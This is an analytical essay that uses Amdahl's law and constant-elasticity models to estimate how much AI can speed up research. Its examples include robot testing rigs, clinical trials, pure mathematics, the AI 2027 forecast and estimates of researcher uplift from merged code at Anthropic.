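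### Testing on several rigs

A rig is a robot together with its cameras, computer and the objects it handles. Three rigs can finish 30 days of independent tests in 10. The other 10 days of tests have to run in order because each test depends on an earlier result. Even with unlimited rigs, the project would take 16 days, so the speedup couldn't exceed 6.25 without faster coding or fewer tests.

Xiao and colleagues measured how the time to solve a task changes with more robots. Their fleet had eight identical stations, each with two arms, a computer and its own coding agent. The agents tried out different ideas and copied whatever worked from one another. Going from one station to eight cut the time to solve Push-T from about five hours to two. For inserting pins into holes 4 mm wide, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots therefore made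 the work only 2.5 times as fast for Push-T and at least 2.25 times as fast for pin insertion.

With these figures and s = 8, the formula for calculating p from S and s implies that roughly two-thirds of the work sped up as the fleet grew. The robots were idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for a language model to respond. In the larger fleets, the agents also spent more of their time summarising each other's work. "Mean robot utilization", Xiao and colleagues' term for the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment, fell as the fleet grew. This is close to the time share that Amdahl's law needs, but the law uses the share before the speedup, and here AI agents were already doing the coding.

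Running simulations in parallel has similar limits. When Huang and colleagues used two agents and two simulated environments instead of one of each, the same number of attempts at making toast took 9.2 hours instead of 14.2. Running four copies of another coding agent instead of one made each attempt about 1.9 times as fast on average. The four copies made fewer attempts in total but produced a much better program, which scored 92 instead of 63.

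Rigs cost money and take time to set up. The hours that Xiao and colleagues report exclude the time people and agents spent working out how the robot should reset each scene and recognise success. Zhou and colleagues found that preparing an automatic test station for a new task took one to three hours of human effort, and less than five hours in total. That is little compared with 40 days of testing, but their tasks were fairly simple, such as opening a drawer or moving an object in a toy sink.

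Automatic stations can also work at night. Zhou and colleagues' stations ran about 500 trials in 24 hours and needed human help about three times a day. They compare this with an earlier evaluation of OpenVLA, a general-purpose robot model, which took more than 2,500 trials and 100 hours of human labour. An automatic station is slower per trial, at about 2.9 minutes compared with roughly 2.4 in the earlier evaluation. But one station could finish 2,500 trials in five days, while a person working eight hours a day would need over 12.

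If the team in our example could automate all its testing and speed it up by the same factor of 2.5, testing would take 16 days instead of 40 and the overall speedup would be 4.5. One rig working around the clock would then do better than three rigs that run only during office hours. The comparison is rough because the OpenVLA trials covered several robots and many tasks.

Unattended robots have to avoid breaking things. Zhou and colleagues confine the arm to a safe area, check its motors and restart them after a collision. If that fails, the system calls a person. Xiao and colleagues limit the force of the gripper, so that a badly aimed arm stalls instead of damaging itself or the part. In Anthropic's robot dog experiment, an organiser in the room caught a robot before it ran into a table. The team with Claude had told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, and the other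 team was sitting less than five metres away.

Robots also wear out. According to SoTA Letters, a replacement for a burned-out motor can take two weeks to arrive. A research robot has hundreds of parts, and a single failure can stop it, so the robot breaks down far more often than any one part does. With tenfold faster coding, a two-week halt would lengthen our project from 46 days to 60. Without AI, the same halt would lengthen it from 100 days to 114, so the speedup would drop from 2.17 to 1.9. A team with three rigs could carry on with the other two, a benefit that the calculation for parallel rigs leaves out.

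### Needing fewer rounds of testing

A project like this one consists of N cycles, each with some coding and then some testing. If c is the coding time per cycle and h is the testing time, the whole project takes

T = N(c + h)

Suppose the 100-day project consists of 20 cycles, each with 3 days of coding and 2 days of testing. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, coding takes 0.3 days per cycle and the project takes 20 × 2.3 = 46 days. If the team also needs only 10 cycles, the project takes 23 days. Halving the number of cycles halves the total time, however long each cycle takes, so it doubles the overall speedup from 2.17 to 4.35. This can exceed the ceiling of 2.5 because that ceiling applies only if the team still does all 40 days of testing.

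The team might also run more cycles if faster coding leads it to try more ideas. With 30 cycles instead of 20, the project would take 69 days, and the overall speedup would be only 1.45.

Better decisions could reduce N. In the pin insertion task, the agents that Xiao and colleagues studied went through more than 70 ideas, and a few of those ideas accounted for most of the progress. One, a change to the training method that kept the policy close to the examples it had learned from, raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Two later ideas added about one point each. An agent that could recognise the best ideas in advance would need far fewer cycles, but nobody knows how well an agent could do this.

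What the agent learns from a failure also matters. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents about 28,000 times on nine simulated tasks. The agents often had enough information about what had gone wrong but failed to make the right change to the policy. An agent that misreads a failure wastes a whole cycle, including the testing. Testing may therefore not always be the only bottleneck, and a more capable AI system could shorten the project by reducing N, even if it writes code no faster than the old one.

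A team can also choose the tests within each cycle more carefully. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied the position of the object, the height of the table and the angle of the camera, which gave hundreds of possible combinations per task. After each trial, a statistical model predicted how well the robot would do in the untested combinations and how uncertain each prediction was. The researchers used these predictions to pick the next trial they expected to be most informative. In data from 2,331 real trials across three tasks, this typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with choosing at random.

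That reduces h but not N. If the testing in each cycle fell from 2 days to between 1.2 and 1.6, our project would take 30 to 38 days, a speedup of 2.6 to 3.3. The method also conflicts with parallel testing, because each choice of trial depends on the results so far. A team with three rigs could pick three trials at a time, but would have to pick the second and third without knowing the result of the first.

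A team can skip only so many trials, because success rates from small samples are unreliable. Badithela and colleagues note that most studies test a policy only 20 to 40 times. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 trials, the 95% margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. If it succeeds in 80 of 100, the margin is still about 8 points. Halving the margin takes roughly four times as many trials. A team that tests too little may keep a change that made the robot worse, and then need extra cycles to find out.

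The remedies can be combined. Halving the number of cycles in the version with simulation would cut the total from 28 days to 14, an overall speedup of about 7. This assumes the remaining cycles can rely on simulation as much as the skipped ones. If the team skipped mostly early cycles, which are probably the easiest to simulate, the gain would be smaller.

### Drug development and pure mathematics

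Other fields have very different inelastic shares. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones treats the strength of a field's bottlenecks as one of three things that determine how much AI can accelerate it. In drug development, waiting for clinical trial results is only part of the delay.

Blekhman lists other slow steps in biomedical research. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years, and longer if they must have rare characteristics. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some diseases appear only in old mice. Ethics committees must approve the work, and universities negotiate over who may use the data and materials.

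The three remedies from robotics help less in clinical trials. No simulator can yet replace a patient. Adding clinics can speed up recruitment, much as adding rigs lets a robotics team run more tests, but it can't shorten the wait for each patient's results. Reducing the number of cycles may be the most promising remedy, because choosing a better candidate treatment could spare a company an entire failed trial.

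People can also reorganise the slow steps. Blekhman gives the example of Capable, a start-up that says its laboratory can go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of its platform's six modules designs drugs with AI. To save time, the company built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its experimental procedures in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. This speeds up work on cells and mice but not the human trials that follow.

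Duraisamy guesses that AI could address about 30% of what holds back commercial aviation, where companies have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators. That would limit the overall speedup to about 1.4 times. Robotics companies face similar delays when they want to mass-produce their robots. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China and more than two years in most Western countries. Typical build times for robot prototypes seem to be unpublished, as do the time shares.

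Pure mathematics has almost no physical testing. Duraisamy guesses that AI could address 90% of the work, which limits the overall speedup to 10 times. Making that 90% ten times faster would speed up the whole by only 5.3 times. A computer can check some proofs in milliseconds if someone has written them in a formal language. Anthropic, where Ilie and colleagues work, reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so this shows how fast AI can formalise a known result, not discover a new one. The remaining inelastic part is mostly human, since people still choose which problems are worth solving and need time to understand the proofs.

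## How much the result depends on the assumed shares

Hardly anyone has measured p for a whole research project, so most estimates of the overall speedup use a guessed value. The effect of a wrong guess depends on how much AI speeds up the elastic part.

| Time share of the elastic part (p) | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 100 | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 3.57 | 4.81 | 5 |
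| 0.9 | 1.82 | 5.26 | 9.17 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 6.90 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 9.17 | 50.3 | 100 |

If AI only doubles the speed of the elastic part (s = 2), p matters little, because the overall speedup can never exceed s. Two forecasters who put p at 0.5 and 0.9 would predict overall speedups of 1.33 and 1.82. If AI makes that part 100 times faster, the same two forecasters would predict 1.98 and 9.17.

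Errors in p also matter more when p is high. O'Reilly's essay says debugging might add another 10–20% to coding's 20% of a developer's job. Counting it could double p from 0.2 to 0.4, but that raises the ceiling only from 1.25 to 1.67. Raising p from 0.95 to 0.99, a much smaller change, raises the ceiling from 20 to 100. For high values of p, it helps to think about the inelastic share instead, which here falls from 5% to 1%. An estimate of "about 95%" that could mean anything from 93% to 97% implies a ceiling anywhere from 14 to 33. *High performance computing and numerical modelling* (2014), a set of lecture notes, warns that speedups beyond about 100 require "extremely tiny residual serial fractions".

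### Small changes in p and s

Let D be the new duration as a fraction of the old one, so that S = 1/D. Amdahl's law gives D = (1−p) + p/s, which is the same as 1 − p(1−1/s). Raising p by a small amount therefore lowers D by (1−1/s) times that amount. Because S is 1/D, a small fall in D raises S by the size of the fall divided by D², or multiplied by S²:

dS/dp = S²(1−1/s)

Suppose a day of work we had listed as inelastic is really elastic. AI then saves 1−1/s of that day, whatever p is. If AI has already shortened the project, this saving is a larger fraction of the time that remains, which accounts for one factor of S. The other factor appears because that fraction applies to a speedup that is already S. With s = 100, one more percentage point of p adds about 0.04 to the overall speedup when p is 0.5, and more than 0.8 when p is 0.9. With s = 2, it adds less than 0.02 in either case.

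Gustafson called the curve "unforgivingly steep" near the point where none of the work is sequential, and gave its slope there as roughly −N² for N processors. This matches the size of the derivative, S²(1−1/s), which equals s² − s when p = 1 because S then equals s. On a machine with 1,024 processors, a sequential share of 0.01% cuts the speedup from 1,024 to about 929.

Now suppose p is fixed and the AI gets slightly better. A 1% gain in s shortens the elastic part by about 1%. The project gets shorter by 1% of whatever time the elastic part still takes, so the percentage gain in S is the elastic part's share of the new, shorter duration:

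(% gain in S) / (% gain in s) = (p/s) / ((1−p) + p/s)

With p = 0.9, the elastic part takes up 82% of the new duration at s = 2, 47% at s = 10 and 8% at s = 100. A 1% gain in s therefore raises S by 0.82%, 0.47% and 0.08%, respectively. A forecaster should work on estimating s when it is small, but p matters much more when s is large.

Jones derives a similar rule based on shares of spending in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. If machines get 1% better at their tasks, research progress speeds up by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. Jones often takes this share to be a third, because labour accounts for about two-thirds of spending in American and OECD statistics, but notes that much of the remaining third pays for buildings and materials. The machines' share falls as they improve, so using today's share would overstate the benefit of a large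 improvement.

### The part speedup that a target requires

Sometimes we know the overall speedup we want and need to know how good the AI must be. Solving Amdahl's law for s gives

s = p / (1/S − 1 + p)

Doubling the overall speed means S is 2, so the formula becomes s = p/(p − 0.5). If p is 0.6, AI has to make the elastic part 6 times as fast. If p is 0.55, it has to be 11 times as fast, and if p is 0.51, 51 times. If p is 0.5, the denominator is zero, and no speedup of the elastic part is enough to double the overall speed.

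| p | To go 2 times as fast | To go 5 times as fast | To go 10 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0.55 | 11 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.6 | 6 | impossible | impossible |
| 0.9 | 2.25 | 9 | impossible |
| 0.95 | 2.1 | 6.3 | 19 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 11 |

A finite part speedup s can reach the target speedup S only if the inelastic share is less than 1/S. When the share is just below that limit, a small error in p greatly changes the required s.

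Jones finds the same kind of jump when calculating what would make research progress ten times as fast. In one example, if people still have to do half the research tasks they do today, no improvement in machines is enough. If they have to do 40%, machines must become about 100 times as productive, and if they have to do 20%, about 10 times. These figures don't match the table because Jones assumes research groups can move money towards the tasks that slow them down, which raises the limit on the speedup.

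We can also use the limit to check a forecast. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises AI 2027, a forecast in which AI automates AI research. It lists the speedups the forecast assumes at successive stages: 5 times with a superhuman coder, 25 with a superhuman AI researcher, 250 with a superintelligent AI researcher and 2,000 with artificial superintelligence. For Amdahl's law to allow these speedups, the inelastic share could be at most 20%, 4%, 0.4% and 0.05% respectively. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, the critic admitted misunderstanding parts of the forecast but still had trouble accepting the very high speedups.

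A reply in the discussion of that essay, under the heading *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, gives the example of AI research made up of 200 activities, 10 of which AI barely helps with. The example assumes that those 10 make up at least 1% of the work, which limits the speedup to a factor of 100. If they took 5% of the time, in proportion to their number, the limit would be a factor of 20. According to the reply, though, choosing excellent experiments could partly make up for being slow at running them.

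### Averaging over uncertain shares

Suppose we think p is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.80 to 0.98. The average p is 0.89, which gives a ceiling of 1/0.11 = 9.1. But if we calculate the ceiling for every p in the range and then take the average, we get

ln(0.20/0.02) / 0.18 = 12.8

The two answers differ because the ceiling rises faster and faster as p increases, from 5 at the bottom of the range to 50 at the top. Values of p above 0.95 make up a sixth of the range but contribute 40% of the average ceiling. The ceiling is lower than that average, 12.8, in about two-thirds of cases.

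The difference shrinks when s is small. With s = 10, the overall speedup is 5.0 at the average p, and the average speedup is 5.3. With s = 2, both are about 1.8.

The average ceiling also depends heavily on the highest value we allow for p. If p could be as high as 0.999, the average would be 26.6, and if p could reach 1, the average would be infinite. The median ceiling would rise only from 9.1 to 10. Anyone who reports an average should therefore state the highest value they allow for p and explain why they chose it.

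The right way to average speedups depends on what we want to know, a problem Nematallah (2026) discusses for computer performance in *One Mean Can't Rule Them All*. The harmonic mean is right when total duration matters, and the ordinary arithmetic mean is right when the amount of work done in a given time matters.

Suppose two projects would each take 100 days without AI, one with p = 0.80 and the other with p = 0.98. If AI makes the elastic work instantaneous, they take 20 days and 2 days, which are speedups of 5 and 50. A team doing one after the other needs 22 days instead of 200, a speedup of 9.1, which is the harmonic mean of 5 and 50. If one team instead spends 100 days repeating the first kind of project while another team does the same with the second, they finish 5 and 50 projects instead of one each, or 27.5 times as many in total. This is the arithmetic mean, and it is the better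 measure if all the finished projects are equally valuable.

For a single project with an uncertain p, the median is usually the best single number, because the true speedup is as likely to be above it as below it. For a schedule or a budget, we should average the durations instead. In the example with p between 0.80 and 0.98, the average duration is 11% of the original if the elastic work takes no time. The average speedup is useful to someone whose benefit grows in proportion to the speedup, such as a funder supporting many laboratories. If the low and high ends would lead to different decisions, we should also give the range. In this example, the middle 80% of ceilings run from about 5.5 to 26.

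Treating every p in the range as equally likely is also an assumption. If every ceiling from 5 to 50 were equally likely instead, the endpoints would be the same, but the mean and median would both be 27.5.

### Speeding up the inelastic part

If the inelastic part becomes k times as fast, the new duration is (1−p)/k + p/s times the old one, and the ceiling on the speedup is k/(1−p). Making the inelastic part twice as fast doubles the ceiling, whatever p is.

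With p = 0.9 and s = 100, the overall speedup is 9.17. Doubling s to 200 raises it to 9.57, but doubling the speed of the inelastic part instead raises it to 16.9. Making the inelastic part 10% faster, with s still at 100, gives 10.01, slightly more than the 10 we would get from an infinitely fast elastic part. The assumption that AI does not speed up the inelastic part therefore needs a good justification.

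A 1% gain saves more time in whichever part currently takes longer. In the ten-day job with s = 4, both parts take two days, so a 1% gain in either saves the same amount. The two parts take the same time when s = p/(1−p), and the overall speedup is then half the ceiling. If s is higher, improving the inelastic part helps more.

Nematallah gives an example with two parts that take the same amount of time at first. Making one part 10 times as fast saves as much time as making both about 1.8 times as fast. Once the first part is 1.8 times as fast, making it another 5.5 times as fast saves only as much time as making the other part 1.8 times as fast.

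AI can also take over work that used to be inelastic. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of improvement in AI research. AI gets more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it can already do, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. In Amdahl's law, the first raises s and the second raises p. Suppose the inelastic part is 10% of a project, and AI takes over half of it and does that work 100 times as fast, like the rest. The overall speedup rises from 9.17 to 16.8, almost the same as if the whole inelastic part had become twice as fast.

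### Judging someone else's estimate

1. Ask for the elastic part's share of elapsed time before AI, not its share of tasks or staff hours. If the forecast covers several years, ask whether the share stays fixed.
2. Check that the inelastic share is less than 1 divided by the predicted speedup. If it isn't, the prediction needs a faster inelastic part.
3. Keep s fixed, and recalculate the overall speedup with half and then double the inelastic share.
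4. Go back to the original p, and recalculate with half and then double the part speedup.
5. See whether the conclusion changes. A forecast is fragile if it depends on a p that nobody has measured and the result changes greatly in step 3 but little in step 4.

If p = 0.95 and s = 100, the predicted speedup is 16.8. Halving the inelastic share (1 − p) raises the speedup to 28.8, and doubling it lowers the speedup to 9.2. Halving or doubling s changes the speedup only to 14.5 or 18.3, so the prediction depends mainly on the guess for p.

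A large speedup in one part of a project tells us little about the overall speedup unless we know what share of the project's time that part took. Wang (2026), in *Between Spark and Silicon*, mentions that Synopsys, which makes chip design software, reported a speedup of up to 50 times in one workflow for producing validated code that describes a chip's logic. If that workflow originally took 20% of a chip project's time, a 50-times speedup would make the whole project 1.24 times as fast. If it took half, the project would be 1.96 times as fast. Wang also warns against multiplying or comparing such figures from different companies, because they cover different tasks and start from different baselines.

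If someone has measured both S and s, we can check the claimed share by calculating p from them. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) recommends this for complex computers, where it considers calculating the share directly to be hopeless. With s = 100, p is 0.898 if the measured overall speedup is 9, and 0.909 if it is 10. Even a rough measurement of S therefore gives a precise estimate of p, as long as the project meets the assumptions of Amdahl's law. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a wish list of quantities that AI companies could measure and publish. Time shares from before AI would be especially useful for checking claimed shares.

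Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift at Anthropic is sensitive to the share of time that researchers are assumed to have spent coding before AI. The simplest version raises the eightfold increase in code to the power of this share, β. Unlike Amdahl's law, this lets extra code partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people said was reasonable, and gets 8^0.5 = 2.83, but says that a more thorough analysis should vary β. If β is a third, the uplift is 2, and if it is a fifth, the uplift is about 1.5.

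The eightfold increase is uncertain too. In an experiment by METR in early 2025, developers wrote more lines of code when they could use AI, and Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83 times as many. If the same is true at Anthropic, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times, and β has to be above 0.47 for the uplift to exceed 2. But this calculation assumes that AI helps only with coding. If AI also makes the other work 1.3 times as fast, β only has to be above about 0.36, even with the correction for longer code.

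## Allowing for a shift of effort between fast and slow work

When AI speeds up part of a project, people do more of the work that has become fast and use it to avoid some of the work that is still slow. Amdahl's law can understate the overall speedup because it assumes that a project needs the same mix of work with AI as without it. If coding gets ten times as fast, the team with the robot arm can write more checks into its program, catch more faults before each test and run the arm fewer times. Some of the old testing may have been worthwhile only because coding was slow.

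The size of the error depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. It is unrelated to the elastic part of a project. If AI makes one kind of work s times as fast and people choose the best mix of the two kinds, the amount of that work relative to the other rises by a factor of s^σ. With s = 10, this ratio stays the same if σ is 0, rises by a factor of 3.2 if σ is 0.5, and by a factor of 10 if σ is 1.

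Economists call two things complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Kwa gives left and right shoes as an example of complements, and butter and margarine as an example of substitutes.

### The constant-elasticity model

The usual model assumes that σ is the same however much of each kind of work people do. Let fᵢ be the share of time that part i took before AI, and let qᵢ be the amount of that work people do now, divided by the amount they did before. Output, also relative to its level before AI, is

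Y = (Σ fᵢqᵢ^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ−1)/σ

Suppose people have the same total time as before and divide it so as to get the most output. The best choice is to spend time on part i in proportion to fᵢsᵢ^(σ−1), where sᵢ is the speedup of that part. Substituting this into the formula for output gives the overall speedup:

S = (Σ fᵢsᵢ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

In this model, doubling every kind of work doubles the output. S is therefore both how many times more research people do in a given time and how many times faster they finish a given amount.

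If σ is 0, both exponents are −1 and the formula becomes S = 1/Σ(fᵢ/sᵢ), which is Amdahl's law for several parts. If σ is exactly 1, the formula would require dividing by zero, but we can see what it approaches. When σ is close to 1, sᵢ^(σ−1) is approximately 1 + (σ−1) ln sᵢ. Adding up the parts and raising the sum to the power 1/(σ−1) then gives approximately e^(Σ fᵢ ln sᵢ), which is the same as

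S = Π sᵢ^fᵢ

The symbol Π means we multiply the terms together. Economists call this formula the Cobb–Douglas form. Kwa's simplest estimate, 8^0.5, is an example with two parts, one of which has a speedup of 1.

Here is what happens if the elastic part took half the time before AI and becomes ten times as fast:

| σ | Overall speedup | Time now spent on the elastic part | Elastic work done, compared with before | Inelastic work done, compared with before |
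| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.82 | 9% | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 24% | 4.8 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | 10 times | the same |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% | 18 times | 0.18 times |

People move time between tasks even when σ is 0. They need only a little time for the fast work, so they spend the rest on the slow work and do 1.8 times as much of each. When σ is 0.5, they still move time towards the slow work, but they do much more fast work per unit of slow work. When σ is 2, they nearly abandon the slow work.

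The value of σ matters less when the part speedup is small. If AI only doubles the speed of the elastic part in this example, S is 1.33 at σ = 0 and 1.41 at σ = 1.

### What happens to the ceiling

If σ is below 1 and the elastic part becomes infinitely fast, its term in the sum disappears. With two parts, the ceiling is then

(1/(1−p))^(1/(1−σ))

This is Amdahl's ceiling raised to the power 1/(1−σ). At σ = 0.5 the power is 2, so a ceiling of 2 becomes 4, and a ceiling of 10 becomes 100. At σ = 0.8 the power is 5, and a ceiling of 2 becomes 32. At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, and when p is 0.5 the overall speedup is the square root of s, or 10 when s is 100 and about 32 when s is 1,000.

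In the robotics project with 60 days of coding and 40 of testing, making the coding ten times as fast gave an overall speedup of 2.17, with a ceiling of 2.5. If σ were 0.5, the speedup would be about 2.9 and the ceiling 6.25.

A σ of 1 or more is implausible for work that a project can't do without. At σ = 1, enough fast work could make up for almost any reduction in the slow work, and above 1 the team could drop the slow work entirely. But no amount of computer modelling can replace a clinical trial that a regulator requires.

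The formula also assumes that people can move their time to where it is most useful. A researcher who spends less time coding can spend more time planning experiments, but the extra hours don't make cells grow faster. The model therefore suits questions about how researchers use their working time better than questions about how long a project takes. A programmer may also need months of training to do the slow work, so σ is probably lower just after a new AI system arrives than a few years later.

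### Two interchangeable lines of research

Shifting effort helps most when two kinds of work serve the same purpose. A participant in the forum discussion of *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* imagined AI researchers dividing their work equally between two lines of research that are about equally good and produce the same kind of progress. In this example, AI speeds up the first by a factor of 30 and is useless for the second.

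Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.94, because half the work goes no faster. But the researchers don't need the slow line of work, so they can all move to the fast one. The participant thought this could make progress more than 10 times as fast, depending on how quickly returns diminish.

If returns didn't diminish, progress would be 30 times as fast. Returns usually do diminish, because researchers try the most promising ideas first. Suppose doubling the progress on a line takes four times as much work. Moving everyone to the first line doubles the hours spent on it, and AI makes each hour 30 times as productive, so the line gets 60 times as much work. Its progress rises by a factor of √60, or 7.7. But the line used to supply only half of all progress, so the total is 3.9 times what it was. For the total to exceed 10, doubling the progress on a line would have to take less than about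 2.6 times as much work.

Another participant agreed that switching would help somewhat, but doubted that senior developers could set tasks for many fast AI assistants and check all the results. The example leaves out this work, which would itself be slow.

### Estimating researcher uplift from the amount of code

The figure of eight times as much merged code per day comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In July 2026, Kwa used the constant-elasticity model to estimate researcher uplift from this figure.

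In the examples so far, we knew how much faster AI made the elastic work. Here we know only how much more code people produce. Call this factor M. It is the coding speedup, s, multiplied by the change in the share of time people spend coding. If researchers divide their time in the best way, the model gives

M = s^σ / S^(σ−1)

where S is now the researcher uplift. Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that AI doesn't speed up anything else. For each value of σ, setting M to 8 then determines both the coding speedup and the uplift.

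| σ | Coding speedup needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes, even though the coding speedup varies enormously. If σ is low, researchers move most of their time from coding to other research, so they can produce eight times as much code only if coding has become extremely fast. If σ is high, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speedup is enough to explain the extra code.

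This stability is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that when M is about 7.4 (e²), varying σ near 1 has almost no effect on the uplift. If the real increase in code were 4.4 times, the uplift would be 2.23 at σ = 0.5 and 1.97 at σ = 2. The result also depends on how much time researchers spent coding before AI.

With σ = 0, no coding speedup could explain the figure. Amdahl's law keeps the mix of work fixed, so code could increase only as much as other work did. Researchers who used to spend half their time on other work could at most double that work by giving up coding altogether, so code could at most double too. Kwa considers it reasonable to believe that coding has become less than 23 times as fast and that contributors still spend more than 17% of their time on it. These bounds would put σ at 0.5 or more.

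That argument depends on researchers dividing their time well. Someone who is confident that code can't replace other research work could instead conclude from the same figure that people are writing a lot of code with little research value. Kwa mentions convenience, enjoyment and company policy as reasons they might do this. In METR's experiment in early 2025, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes this partly to inexperience with AI, which wouldn't apply at Anthropic.

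Records of how people spend their time would help estimate σ, as Kwa suggests. In the model, the ratio of coding time to other time changes by a factor of s^(σ−1). If coding becomes ten times as fast and its share of the week falls from 50% to 24%, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.32, which is 10^(−0.5), so σ is 0.5. If the share stays at 50%, σ is 1.

### Doubts about the extra code

Eight times as much code may not be eight times as valuable, because AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick chart, more than code in which a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa therefore tried a second model that separates the two, with σ = 0.5 between low-stakes and high-stakes code and σ = 1 between code and everything else. Kwa set the speedup of high-stakes code to the cube root of the speedup of low-stakes code. If low-stakes code took between 30% and 90% of coding time before AI, the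 model gives an uplift of between 2.33 and 2.66.

AI may also use more lines of code to do the same thing. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83, the factor from METR's experiment, lowers the range in the second model to between 1.84 and 2.08, so the uplift might not reach 2. The factor is based on only 10 developers, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57.

Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the increase. AI probably already wrote most of the code at the end of 2025, when code per contributor was 2.5 times its earlier level. That multiple then rose to 5.8 in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 in the second, although Kwa's impression is that the newer models don't write much wordier code. But Kwa also notes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could let the code become more bloated.

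Some of the new code is useful but not very important. People at METR have used AI to diagram the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. The constant-elasticity model already allows for some of this, because each extra unit of code is worth less when σ is low. The estimate would need to fall further only if people write more of this code than the model predicts.

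Kwa's central estimate of the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5. Nate Rush, one of the colleagues who disagree, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single measure. Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much useful code, and the Cobb–Douglas form would give an uplift of only 1.6. Rush is also less sure than Kwa about which people the figure covers. If much of the extra code comes from staff who don't do research, research speeds up less.

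The uplift could also be higher. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. Self-reports like this may be too high, but they suggest that AI helps with more than coding.

The overall speedup in AI research depends on computing power as well as researcher uplift, so even a correct estimate of uplift isn't enough to determine it. Kwa cites a rough conversion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast.

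### Benjamin Jones's model of research

Benjamin Jones applies the constant-elasticity approach to whole research fields in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. The model's three main quantities are the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how strong the bottlenecks between tasks are. Let Z be the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as how long people with a certain heart disease live. Its rate of improvement is

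dZ/dt = ζZ^φ (∫ r(j)^θ dj)^(1/θ)

Here r(j) is the amount of task j that gets done, and the integral adds up all the tasks. ζ is a constant, and φ describes whether progress gets easier or harder as Z rises. θ is the strength of the bottlenecks, the same quantity as in the constant-elasticity model above, so θ = −1 means σ is 0.5. Jones considers negative values of θ, for which σ is below 1.

A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it on people and machines so as to make the fastest progress. Let x be the share of the budget that goes to machines. If machines become λ times as productive at the tasks they already do, progress initially speeds up by a factor of

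((1−x) + xλ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

This is the constant-elasticity formula again, with shares of spending in place of shares of time (Jones writes θ instead of σ). With x = 1/3 and σ = 0.5, infinitely productive machines would make progress (2/3)^(−2) = 2.25 times as fast. But research machines include microscopes and particle accelerators, which smarter AI doesn't directly improve. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, the limit falls to (5/6)^(−2) = 1.44.

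AI could also take over human tasks without getting any better at the average task. Jones works through a case in which machines do half of all tasks but receive only a third of the spending. If machines took over every remaining task with the same average productivity, progress would again be 2.25 times as fast. The gain comes from machines being cheaper than people for the work they do. If machines did half the tasks and also received half the spending, having them do the other half too would bring no gain.

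When both changes happen together, the gains can be much larger. Let γ be the share of all tasks that machines do at the start, and let h be the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do afterwards. The speedup is

(h(1−x) + (x/γ)(1−h(1−γ))λ^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

The table uses x = 1/3 and γ = 1/2. The last column shows the limit if laboratories couldn't substitute one task for another at all.

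| Human tasks that people still do | Machines 100 times as productive, σ = 0.5 | Infinitely productive, σ = 0.5 | Infinitely productive, σ = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 3.4 | 4 | 2 |
| 50% | 6.8 | 9 | 3 |
| 10% | 59 | 225 | 15 |

Jones concludes that widening the range of tasks AI can do matters more than making it extremely good at a few. If AI takes over a quarter of human tasks, even infinite productivity on those tasks makes progress no more than 4 times as fast. Predictions of extreme speedups also depend heavily on σ. In the table, if AI takes over 90% of human tasks, the limit is 225 times as fast with σ = 0.5 but only 15 times with σ = 0.

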